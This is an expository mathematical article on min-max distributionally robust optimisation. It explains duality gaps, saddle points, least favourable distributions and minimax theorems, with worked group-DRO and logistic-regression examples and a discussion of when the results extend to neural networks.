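# Saddle-point assumptions in distributionally robust optimisation, and when they hold for neural networks

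## What is min-max distributionally robust optimisation, and what is its saddle point?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions whose loss depends on chance, when the decision-maker does not know the exact probabilities. The decision-maker specifies a set of candidate probability distributions and picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

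In machine learning the decision is a model, represented by its parameters $\theta$: the coefficients of a logistic regression, say, or the weights of a neural network. A loss $\ell(\theta;z)$ measures how badly the model does on one example $z$, such as a photograph with its correct label. Averaging over a distribution $Q$ of examples gives the expected loss

$$L(\theta,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

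Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises $L(\theta,\hat P)$, where $\hat P$ is the distribution that puts equal weight on every training example.

A good average can hide a bad failure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their ERM network reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average at test time, and 60.0 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background. DRO changes what the training minimises:

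$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;L(\theta,Q).$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, often called the ambiguity set, and the inner maximum is the worst-case risk of the model $\theta$. The formula describes a zero-sum game between the person who chooses the model and a fictitious adversary who chooses the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the model is chosen first and so has to withstand every distribution in the set, while the adversary sees the model and needs only a distribution that gives that model a high risk.

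### What the adversary may choose

Most work on DRO in machine learning uses one of three kinds of uncertainty set. The simplest consists of mixtures of $m$ group distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, where the groups might be the four combinations of bird and background. The adversary chooses non-negative weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that add up to one, which gives the mixture $\sum_g q_gP_g$. The expected loss on this mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary can maximise it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The worst-case risk is therefore the largest group loss, and DRO with this set is called group DRO. The adversary can change how common each group is, but not the distribution within a group.

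A divergence ball gives it more. The ball contains every distribution within a fixed radius of a reference distribution, usually $\hat P$. If $\hat P$ puts probability $\hat p_i$ on example $i$ and $Q$ puts $q_i$ there, the divergence is

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P)=\sum_i \hat p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$ the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. Both become infinite as soon as $Q$ gives weight to anything outside the training data, so this adversary can reweight training examples one by one but cannot invent new ones. Sagawa and colleagues prefer groups because a family as general as a divergence ball can yield overly pessimistic models, fitted to distributions that nobody expects to meet.

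With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves the data points instead of reweighting them. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) describes the adversary as reshaping the reference distribution within a transport budget. Moving a unit of probability from $\hat z$ to $z$ has transport cost $c(z,\hat z)$, typically a power of the distance between the two points, and the ball contains every distribution the adversary can reach at a total cost of at most $r$. If the data are photographs, such a distribution may consist entirely of altered images.

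All of these sets are convex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The expected loss is linear in $Q$ for any model. The adversary therefore maximises a linear function over a convex set, so any difficulty must come from the minimisation over $\theta$.

### Swapping the order of moves

Suppose the adversary had to commit first, and the model-builder could look at the distribution before fitting a model to it. The value of this reversed game is

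$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\min_\theta\;L(\theta,Q).$$

A distribution that solves the reversed problem is called least favourable because the lowest loss any model can reach is higher on it than on any other distribution in the set.

Going second can only help. To see this, take any model $\theta'$ and any permitted distribution $Q'$. Then

$$\min_\theta L(\theta,Q')\;\le\;L(\theta',Q')\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}L(\theta',Q).$$

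The left-hand side does not depend on $\theta'$ and the right-hand side does not depend on $Q'$. So one may pick the $Q'$ that makes the left side largest and the $\theta'$ that makes the right side smallest, and the inequality still holds. Hence the max-min value is at most the min-max value. The argument uses nothing about the shape of the loss, and it covers neural networks as well as linear models. The difference,

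$$\Delta=\min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}L(\theta,Q)-\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\min_\theta L(\theta,Q)\;\ge\;0,$$

is the duality gap.

A saddle point is a pair $(\theta^*,Q^*)$ that satisfies two inequalities at once, for every model $\theta$ and every $Q$ in the uncertainty set:

$$L(\theta^*,Q)\;\le\;L(\theta^*,Q^*)\;\le\;L(\theta,Q^*).$$

The left inequality means that $Q^*$ is a worst-case distribution for the model $\theta^*$, and the right one means that $\theta^*$ is an ordinary minimiser of the expected loss on $Q^*$. Neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, so the pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

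Saddle points and the duality gap are connected as follows: a saddle point exists exactly when the gap is zero and both outer problems have solutions, that is, when some model reaches the min-max value and some distribution reaches the max-min value. In one direction, let $(\theta^*,Q^*)$ be a saddle point. Then

$$\min_\theta\max_Q L(\theta,Q)\le\max_Q L(\theta^*,Q)=L(\theta^*,Q^*)=\min_\theta L(\theta,Q^*)\le\max_Q\min_\theta L(\theta,Q).$$

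The first term is never smaller than the last, so all of them are equal; $\theta^*$ solves the min-max problem and $Q^*$ the max-min problem. In the other direction, let both values equal $v$, let $\theta^*$ be a robust model and $Q^*$ a least favourable distribution. Then

$$v=\min_\theta L(\theta,Q^*)\le L(\theta^*,Q^*)\le\max_Q L(\theta^*,Q)=v,$$

and equality throughout gives both saddle-point inequalities. The proof does not care which robust model or which least favourable distribution one starts from. If the gap is zero, any of the former pairs with any of the latter.

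Equal min-max and max-min values do not guarantee a saddle point, because a minimum can fail to exist, in which case "min" means the greatest lower bound. For example, if the uncertainty set contains a single distribution and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ may be any real number, both values are 0, but the loss is positive at every $\theta$, so there is no saddle point. The usual classification loss behaves the same way on data that a model can separate perfectly, because larger parameters always lower it further. Shafiee and colleagues therefore treat equal values and the existence of a saddle point as separate results.

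### A worked example

Suppose the model has one parameter, $\theta$, and there are two groups, with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12$. The first group's loss is lowest at $\theta=0$ and the second's at $\theta=1$. The second group is also harder, since its loss is at least 0.5 for every $\theta$.

The second loss exceeds the first by $1.5-2\theta$, so it is larger when $\theta<0.75$, and it falls as $\theta$ increases over that range. Above 0.75, the first loss is larger and rises with $\theta$. The robust model, which minimises the worst-case risk, therefore has $\theta=0.75$, where each group has a loss of 0.5625.

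If the adversary goes first, with weight $q$ on the first group and $1-q$ on the second, the weighted loss is $q\theta^2+(1-q)\left[(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12\right]$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\theta=1-q$, and substituting that back gives a minimum of $(1-q)(q+\tfrac12)$. The adversary maximises this by choosing $q=0.25$, which gives $0.75\times0.75=0.5625$, the same value as when the model is chosen first. Minimising the loss under these weights gives $\theta=0.75$, the robust model.

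| Weights on groups 1 and 2 | Minimising $\theta$ | Weighted loss | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Equal weights give a worst loss of 0.75, a third more than the lowest achievable. The right weights make the slopes of the two weighted losses cancel at $\theta=0.75$. There the first loss rises at a rate of 1.5 and the second falls at a rate of 0.5, so the second group needs three times the weight of the first.

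### The demanding half

One of the two saddle-point inequalities is easier to satisfy because it only requires a worst-case distribution for the robust model, which usually exists and can often be written down. With finitely many groups, it is the distribution of the group with the highest loss. With a Kullback-Leibler ball around finitely many training examples, the adversary maximises a linear function over a closed and bounded set of weights, so a maximum always exists. Wasserstein balls need more care because their distributions are not limited to finitely many points, but Kuhn and colleagues prove that these balls are compact in the required sense when the reference distribution has finite moments of the right order. A maximum then exists if the loss is upper semicontinuous (it never jumps down at a limit point) and does not grow too fast with distance.

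A worst-case distribution does not always exist. For example, a total-variation ball lets the adversary move a fixed small share of the probability anywhere. If the space of examples is unbounded and the loss keeps rising towards a limit as examples move further out, the adversary can always raise the expected loss slightly by moving that share further. This is more a technical nuisance than a serious obstacle, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is a neural network.

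The right inequality is much stricter, because the robust model must have the lowest expected loss of any parameter setting on that same distribution. In the example, both groups have a loss of 0.5625 at $\theta=0.75$, so every choice of weights is a worst-case distribution for the robust model. But the robust model minimises the expected loss only when the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If all the weight is on the second group, for instance, minimising the expected loss gives $\theta=1$, which has a worst loss of 1.

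So a distribution that hurts the robust model most (a best reply to that model) need not be least favourable, even though the least favourable distribution at a saddle point is always a best reply. Shafiee and colleagues saw this difference in an image classification experiment. The images their solver produced as a best reply to the robust classifier could deceive only an algorithm, whereas those from the least favourable distribution could also deceive a human.

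Papers sometimes present the demanding half of the saddle-point condition as if it needed only weak assumptions. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, write that "under some mild conditions" there is a distribution $P'$ for which the min-max value equals the minimum of the ordinary expected loss on $P'$. If $P'$ belongs to the uncertainty set and a robust model exists, this is equivalent to the saddle-point condition, because the max-min value is then at least as large as the min-max value, so the gap is zero and $P'$ is least favourable. Whether the conditions are mild depends on the model. The standard minimax theorems guarantee the result for losses that are convex in $\theta$. Sagawa and colleagues prove it for that case and also give a nonconvex loss for which it fails.

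### The other duality

The DRO literature uses the word "duality" for a second fact as well, and the two are easy to confuse. This one concerns the inner maximum alone, for a model that stays fixed. For a Wasserstein ball of radius $r>0$ it takes the form

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}L(\theta,Q)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_z\big(\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,\hat z)\big)\Big]\right\},$$

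again with bounds in place of maxima and minima where these do not exist. The left side is a search over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions. On the right there is a single number $\lambda$, which acts as a price for moving data. For each training example $\hat z$ the adversary looks for the replacement $z$ that raises the loss most after paying for the move, and the outer minimum sets the price so that the total respects the budget.

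Shafiee and colleagues state this identity for any $\theta$, under continuity and integrability conditions on how the loss varies with the data. It does not require convexity in $\theta$, because $\theta$ is held fixed. The adversary's problem is linear in $Q$ over a convex set, and a deep network with fixed parameters is a function of $z$ alone. Substituting the right-hand side into the DRO problem and minimising over $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together gives an exact reformulation, which is nonconvex if the loss is nonconvex in $\theta$.

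The model still moves first and the adversary still responds, because the identity only rewrites the adversary's maximisation as a minimisation over $\lambda$. It can hold even when the duality gap $\Delta$ is large and no distribution has the robust model as its minimiser. Authors use "strong duality" both for this identity and for a zero gap, so the meaning of a claim that strong duality holds for a neural network depends on which variables the maximum and minimum range over. If the minimum is over $\lambda$, the claim is irrelevant to whether a saddle point exists.

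### Approximate saddle points

Exact equality is a lot to ask of a trained network, or of any numerical method. Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Nonlinear Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define a weaker notion. A pair $(\theta_\varepsilon,Q_\varepsilon)$ is an $\varepsilon$-saddle point if

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} L(\theta_\varepsilon,Q)-\varepsilon\;\le\;L(\theta_\varepsilon,Q_\varepsilon)\;\le\;\min_\theta L(\theta,Q_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon.$$

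The adversary can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ through a change of distribution, and the model-builder can lower it by at most $\varepsilon$ through a change of model. Chaining the two inequalities gives

$$\max_Q L(\theta_\varepsilon,Q)\;\le\;\min_\theta L(\theta,Q_\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon.$$

The minimum on the right is at most the max-min value, which is at most the min-max value, so the worst-case risk of $\theta_\varepsilon$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best that any model can achieve. Similarly, the maximum on the left is at least the min-max value, and therefore at least the max-min value, so $Q_\varepsilon$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of least favourable. The duality gap is also at most $2\varepsilon$, so a game with a gap of 0.2 has no $\varepsilon$-saddle point for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, however long one trains. Because $\varepsilon$ is measured in units of loss,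 a value that is negligible when losses are around 2 may be too large to be useful when they are around 0.05.

Papers on algorithms have a related quantity that they, too, call a duality gap. *Stochastic Saddle-Point Optimization for Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) uses the name for a property of one candidate pair $(\tilde\theta,\tilde Q)$, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_{Q} L(\theta=\tilde\theta,Q)-\min_\theta L(\theta,\tilde Q),$$

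while *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) has the more helpful term "saddle point gap". This number is the sum of three non-negative parts: the distance of $\tilde\theta$ from the best worst-case risk, the duality gap $\Delta$ of the game itself, and the distance of $\tilde Q$ from least favourable. A better algorithm can shrink the first and the third. Nothing the algorithm does affects $\Delta$. If the saddle point gap of a pair is at most $\varepsilon$, the pair is an $\varepsilon$-saddle point; conversely, every $\varepsilon$-saddle point has a saddle point gap of at most $2\varepsilon$.

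In the two-group example, the candidate pair is $\theta=0.5$ with half the weight on each group. Its saddle point gap is $0.75-0.5=0.25$, of which 0.1875 is the model's excess worst-case risk and 0.0625 is the adversary's shortfall, while $\Delta$ is zero. The pair is therefore a 0.25-saddle point, and the general bound on the excess risk, $2\varepsilon=0.5$, is well above the actual 0.1875.

Computing the saddle point gap requires a maximisation over distributions and a minimisation over models. The maximisation takes little compute for groups and for many divergence balls. For the minimisation, *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses standard convex solvers, which find the true minimum. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee in general. The true minimum may be lower than the loss reached by training on $\tilde Q$, so a saddle point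 gap computed from that loss can be too small but never too large.

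## What does a saddle point allow one to conclude?

At a saddle point $(\theta^*,Q^*)$, the robust model minimises the expected loss under $Q^*$, so any theory about training on a fixed distribution applies to it. Shafiee and colleagues find the robust model particularly attractive because it solves the same kind of problem one would solve if one knew the true distribution.

The form of $Q^*$ sometimes reveals the form of the model. Shafiee and colleagues cite a result on estimating a signal from noisy measurements, where the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian distribution and the loss is the mean squared error. The least favourable distribution is also Gaussian. The best estimator for a Gaussian is a linear function of the measurements plus a constant, so the robust estimator has that form too, even though the problem does not require it.

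Wang and Wang go further and read DRO as a way of finding what they call the "best" candidate distribution in the uncertainty set, to stand in for the unknown true one. But a least favourable distribution is the hardest one in the set, and that is no reason to think it is close to the true distribution. In the two-parabola example, it puts 75 per cent of the weight on the second group, whatever that group's share of the population.

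A more demanding use comes from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They have labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, but only unlabelled data from the place where the model will work. The features follow the distribution at that place, and the adversary mixes the sources' conditional distributions of the label given the features. The model is a logistic regression with two or more classes. Its expected loss is

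$$\phi(\theta,\gamma)=\sum_l\gamma_l\,\theta^\top\mu^{(l)}+S(\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ holds the adversary's weights, $\mu^{(l)}$ records how labels and features go together in source $l$, and $S$ depends only on the features. Guo and colleagues prove that the robust model is unique and that it minimises $\phi(\theta,\gamma^*)$ for a suitable fixed weight vector $\gamma^*$.

Guo and colleagues' confidence intervals for the model's coefficients require $\theta^*$ to be the minimiser for some fixed weights $\gamma^*$. The estimated robust model often is not even approximately normally distributed, because the adversary's weights come from the same data and may behave erratically. If the weights were held at $\gamma^*$, the model would be an ordinary minimiser and standard normal theory would apply. Since $\gamma^*$ is unknown, they generate 500 or 1,000 perturbed weight vectors, discard the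 extreme ones, compute a normal interval for each of the rest and take the union. With enough draws, one vector lies very close to $\gamma^*$, and its interval alone gives the union the promised coverage. If no fixed weights had $\theta^*$ as their minimiser, there would be no $\gamma^*$ to approximate and this argument would fail.

### The weights as a recipe for data

In group DRO, $Q^*$ is a list of group proportions that one could use to assemble a training set. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the set would contain three examples from the second group for every one from the first, and ordinary training would follow.

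Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, apply this idea to a dispute over unfair machine learning systems. Some people want to fix the data so that every relevant group is well represented. Others blame the training method or the purpose of the whole system. For convex losses, Słowik and Bottou partly support both sides, because minimising the worst group loss produces a model that ordinary training would also produce on a suitably weighted dataset. In each round, one version of the algorithm they describe adds another copy of the examples from the group with the highest loss, which increases that group's weight in the dataset, and then trains again. For nonconvex losses, they prove a weaker connection.

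Their example is a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group. Ordinary training classifies 97 per cent of the majority and 58 per cent of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83 and 82 per cent correctly. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent, but this average weights the two groups equally. If the majority made up more than about 63 per cent of the population, overall accuracy would fall. Someone has to judge whether that fall is acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine it.

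Słowik and Bottou make the decision explicit by subtracting a calibration constant $r_g$ from the loss $L_g$ of each group, so that DRO minimises the largest value of $L_g(\theta)-r_g$. One natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone can reach. In the two-parabola example these constants are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. The robust model moves from $\theta=0.75$ to $\theta=0.5$, and the least favourable weights move from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5 each. The recommended training set changes even though the groups and the models stay the same, which is why Słowik and Bottou conclude that no training set is universally robust.

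A high weight can also be a poor guide to what data to collect. Suppose one group's photographs come from poor cameras, and its loss stays the highest under any model. DRO without calibration then optimises for that group alone, and may make performance on other groups much worse for a small gain. Following the weights would mean taking more pictures with the same poor cameras. Słowik and Bottou recommend first finding the best achievable performance on each group separately. If that performance is unacceptable for a group, DRO cannot help, since no single model does better on a group than the best model for that group.

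The weights may not even be well determined. In simulations by Guo and colleagues with two sources, 400 labelled examples from each and 20 features, the estimated weight on the first source varied widely between 0 and 1 across 500 repetitions when the sources were similar. If two sources are identical, only their combined weight affects the loss, so any split between them is equally good. The robust model can still be unique, but the weights from a single run may not be reliable evidence of which source matters.

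### Lower bounds and the order of play

For any distribution in the uncertainty set, the saddle point gap of a model and that distribution is an upper bound on the model's excess worst-case risk. This bound certifies how close the model is to optimal, whether or not a saddle point exists. If one does exist, some distribution makes the certificate exact. In the two-parabola example, replacing equal weights with the least favourable ones lowers the certificate for $\theta=0.5$ from 0.25 to the true excess of 0.1875. With a duality gap of $\Delta$, the certificate is at least $\Delta$, even for a perfectly robust model.

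When the gap is zero, one can also solve whichever version of the game is more convenient. Shafiee and colleagues show that the reversed problem, where the adversary commits first, reduces to a finite convex programme under essentially the same conditions as the original. Guo and colleagues use the swap in a proof, where they replace $S$ with a quadratic approximation and let the weights come first, which gives a closed formula for the model. If the sources are not too similar, their bound on the estimation error improves from order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ to order $(d/n)^{1/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the size of the smallest source.

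*Disciplined Saddle Programming* (2023) describes software that uses the same structure. It covers fitting a model when the weights on individual data points are unknown but lie in a convex set. In one special case, the objective is the model's worst loss on any $k$ of the data points. Convex optimisation tools suit the problem because the weighted loss is convex in the parameters and linear in the weights.

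For neural networks, the structure has to come from somewhere else. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) considers a form of DRO in which one network makes predictions and another generates the adversary's distribution. It treats this game as "hidden convex–concave", meaning convex–concave in what the networks compute rather than in their parameters. The claim depends heavily on its proviso, "under appropriate regularization". Even the adversary's side of the structure is no longer automatic, because a network that can generate two distributions may not be able to generate a mixture of them.

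The reversed game can also be used to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. A worst-case distribution is chosen for one model, whereas a least favourable distribution $Q^*$ depends only on the class of models. Shafiee and colleagues therefore propose $Q^*$ as a systematic source of examples that transfer from one model to another. No model in the class has an expected loss on $Q^*$ below the max-min value. When the gap is zero, that value equals the robust model's worst-case risk, so no model in the class beats the robust one on $Q^*$. This guarantee applies only to average loss, so an individual altered image may still fool one model and not another.

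### Picking the wrong worst-case distribution

A robust model's worst-case distribution can differ from the distribution on which ordinary training would have produced that model. In the two-parabola example, every weighting is a worst-case distribution for the robust model, so a solver may return the one that puts all the weight on group 1. Training on that group alone gives $\theta=0$, whose worst loss is 1.5, compared with 0.5625 for the robust model.

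In group DRO, several groups often tie for the highest loss, because a robust model is often at a point where improving one group would harm another. Each tied group is then a worst-case distribution on its own, but often only a mixture of groups is a least favourable distribution.

For convex, differentiable losses with unrestricted parameters, the missing condition is simple to state. Among the groups tied for the highest loss, the weights must make the gradients cancel:

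$$\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta^*)=0.$$

The slopes in the two-parabola example cancel in this way. A model with more parameters has one such equation for each parameter, and a worst-case distribution need not satisfy any of them.

*Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that, for uncertainty sets based on moving data, some least favourable distribution has at most $N+n+1$ distinct points, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the number of parameters. Some problems need that many, so an equivalent training set may contain more distinct examples than the original.

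### When several models minimise the same loss

Even the correct distribution may not lead back to the robust model. Let $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the two groups have losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The worst loss is the larger of the two, which is smallest at $\theta=0.5$, where both are 0.5. If the first group has weight $q$, the weighted loss is

$$q\theta+(1-q)(1-\theta)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\theta.$$

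For a fixed $q$, the minimum over $\theta$ is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, so the adversary does best with $q=0.5$, which again gives a value of 0.5. The gap is zero, and $\theta=0.5$ with equal weights is a saddle point.

Under equal weights, however, the weighted loss is 0.5 for every $\theta$, so retraining could return $\theta=0$, which has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the second. Under unequal weights, the only minimiser is $\theta=0$ if $q>0.5$ and $\theta=1$ if $q<0.5$. No importance weighting therefore makes the robust model the only minimiser, even though that model satisfies the saddle-point condition exactly.

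*Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* objects to computing a least favourable distribution and then training a model on it, because although every robust model minimises the loss on that distribution, a minimiser need not be robust. Its method avoids the second step by computing the model and the distribution together as an approximate saddle point.

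The same difficulty arises in signal estimation. *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2025) notes that the optimal linear estimator may not be unique when the covariance matrix of the measurements is singular, and that it is then hard to tell which solution belongs to the saddle point. If the matrix is singular, some combination of measurements never varies under the least favourable distribution. The estimator's response to that combination does not affect the loss under that distribution, but it can affect the loss under another permitted distribution.

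If $L(\theta,Q^*)$ is strictly convex in $\theta$, it has at most one minimiser, because the model halfway between two different minimisers would have a strictly lower loss. The saddle point guarantees that $\theta^*$ is a minimiser, so it is the only one. Guo and colleagues have strict convexity for every choice of weights, because it comes from $S(\theta)$ and the adversary affects only the linear term. They also require that no combination of features is redundant in the target data.

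Even with uniqueness, recovering the robust model can require very accurate weights. Adding a small penalty $0.1\theta^2$ to both losses in the linear example leaves the robust model at $\theta=0.5$ and changes the least favourable weights to 0.45 and 0.55. Retraining on exactly those weights now gives the robust model, but equal weights give $\theta=0$, and weights of 0.40 and 0.60 give $\theta=1$. An error of 0.05 in the weights therefore raises the worst loss from its minimum of 0.525 to at least 1. In the two-parabola example, where the curvature is ten times as large, the same error would move $\theta$ by only 0.05.

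A neural network almost never has a unique minimiser, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the predictions. These duplicates are harmless, because retraining recovers a robust model as long as every minimiser on $Q^*$ has the same worst-case risk as $\theta^*$. That condition fails if two networks both minimise the average loss on $Q^*$ but one concentrates its errors in a single group.

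## Why is a saddle point automatic for convex losses such as logistic regression?

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a positive label from a vector of features $x$ by the formula $p_\theta(x)=1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top x})$. The label $y$ is 1 or 0, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred:

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y))=\log\!\left(1+e^{\theta^\top x}\right)-y\,\theta^\top x.$$

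The first derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(p_\theta(x)-y)\,x$, and the second is

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))=p_\theta(x)\,(1-p_\theta(x))\,xx^\top.$$

The curvature along any direction $v$ is therefore $p_\theta(x)(1-p_\theta(x))(x^\top v)^2$, which is never negative, so the loss on every example is convex in $\theta$. The label does not appear in the second derivative because it enters the loss only through a term linear in $\theta$.

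An average of convex functions is convex, so $L(\theta,Q)$ is convex in $\theta$ for every distribution $Q$. It is also linear in $Q$, as it is for any model. A game that is convex for the minimising player and linear for the maximising player is the standard setting for minimax theorems.

### From convexity to a saddle point

The best-known general result is the minimax theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958. Let $A$ and $B$ be convex sets, at least one of them compact, and let $f(a,b)$ be a real function on pairs from the two sets. Suppose that for each fixed $b$ the function is quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in $a$, and that for each fixed $a$ it is quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous in $b$. Then

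$$\inf_{a\in A}\,\sup_{b\in B} f(a,b)=\sup_{b\in B}\,\inf_{a\in A} f(a,b).$$

If $A$ is compact, the infima are minima, and if $B$ is compact, the suprema are maxima. A function is quasiconvex if, for every level, the points where it stays below that level form a convex set. Every convex function is quasiconvex, and so are some non-convex functions, such as $\sqrt{|a|}$. The extra generality helps little in DRO, because the expected loss would have to be quasiconvex under every permitted distribution, and a weighted sum of quasiconvex functions, unlike a weighted sum of convex ones, can have several separate valleys.

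Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in the convex case, DRO is equivalent to some importance weighting. They assume that the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$ for every example, and that the set of models $\Theta$ and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ are convex and compact. Under these assumptions, a robust model $\theta^*$ also minimises the expected loss under some distribution $Q^*$ in $\mathcal{Q}$.

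1. As in logistic regression, the expected loss is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $Q$.
2. The worst-case risk is a supremum of continuous functions of $\theta$, so it is lower semicontinuous. Such a function reaches its minimum on a compact set, so a robust model exists. Compactness of $\Theta$ does the work here.
3. By the mirror image of this argument, the lowest loss that any model can reach, $\min_\theta L(\theta,Q)$, is upper semicontinuous in $Q$ and reaches its maximum on the compact set $\mathcal{Q}$. A least favourable distribution $Q^*$ therefore exists.
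4. The min-max and max-min values are equal. This step needs the convexity of the loss and of both sets. Sagawa and colleagues take it from a textbook result for compact sets, but Sion's theorem also covers it.
5. With equal values and both optima in hand, $(\theta^*,Q^*)$ is a saddle point, so $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss on $Q^*$.

The arguments that a robust model and a least favourable distribution exist do not use the convexity of the loss, so they also cover a neural network with bounded weights and a continuous loss. But the equality of the min-max and max-min values depends on convexity. In group DRO, a short geometric argument proves this equality and shows where convexity is used. Let $v$ be the min-max value, and let $C$ contain every list of numbers $(u_1,\dots,u_m)$ for which some model has a loss of at most $u_g$ on each group $g$. If two lists belong to $C$, averaging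 the parameters of their models gives a model whose group losses are at most the average of the two lists, because the losses are convex. So $C$ is a convex set. It contains no list whose entries are all below $v$, since the corresponding model would have a worst-case risk below the minimum.

The lists with all entries below $v$ form a second convex set, which does not meet $C$, and a hyperplane can always separate two such sets. Hence there are weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$, not all zero, such that the weighted sum over any list in $C$ is at least the weighted sum over any list in the second set. None of the weights can be negative: $C$ contains lists with arbitrarily large entries, which would drive the weighted sum towards minus infinity. Rescale the weights to add up to one and let the entries of the second list approach $v$. The result is

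$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\ge v\quad\text{for every model }\theta,$$

so by committing to these weights the adversary secures at least $v$. For a nonconvex loss $C$ may have a dent, with no straight line or plane that fits between the two sets, and this is how the counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues arises.

This argument does not require $\Theta$ to be compact. With finitely many groups, the only remaining condition is that a robust model exists, which the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues already assumes.

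In Guo and colleagues' work on robust classifiers from several data sources, the coefficients of the logistic model may be any real numbers, so the set of models is unbounded. They assume that a robust model $\theta^*$ with bounded coefficients exists, and draw a small ball around it. Their weight vector $\gamma^*$ maximises the lowest loss attainable by any model in the ball. Since the ball is convex and compact, $\theta^*$ and $\gamma^*$ form a saddle point of the game restricted to the ball. This means $\theta^*$ minimises the loss under $\gamma^*$ within the ball, and because it lies at the centre, the gradient there must be zero. The loss is convex, so $\theta^*$ is also its global minimum, and the pair is a saddle point of the unrestricted game too. Guo and colleagues need the ball to keep $\gamma^*$ close to the weights of the quadratic approximation on which their confidence intervals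 rely.

### One intercept and two groups

The simplest logistic regression has no features, only an intercept $\theta$, and gives everybody the same probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have positive labels. The group losses are

$$L_A=-0.9\ln p-0.1\ln(1-p),\qquad L_B=-0.4\ln p-0.6\ln(1-p).$$

The difference $L_A-L_B$ is $-0.5\,\theta$. Group A therefore has the higher loss when $p$ is below 0.5, and its loss falls as $p$ rises towards 0.5. Above 0.5, group B has the higher loss, which rises with $p$. So the robust prediction is $p=0.5$, where both groups have a loss of $\ln 2=0.693$.

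At the least favourable weights, the weighted slopes of the group losses with respect to $\theta$ sum to zero at $p=0.5$. Each group's slope is the prediction minus the group's share of positives, so it is $-0.4$ for A and $0.1$ for B, and the weights must be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A simpler calculation gives the same weights. A model with only an intercept, trained in the ordinary way, predicts the share of positives in its data, which is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.5$ for a mixture of 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B.

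| Weights on A and B | Prediction after training | Weighted loss | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.424 | 1.424 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.876 | 0.673 | 0.876 |

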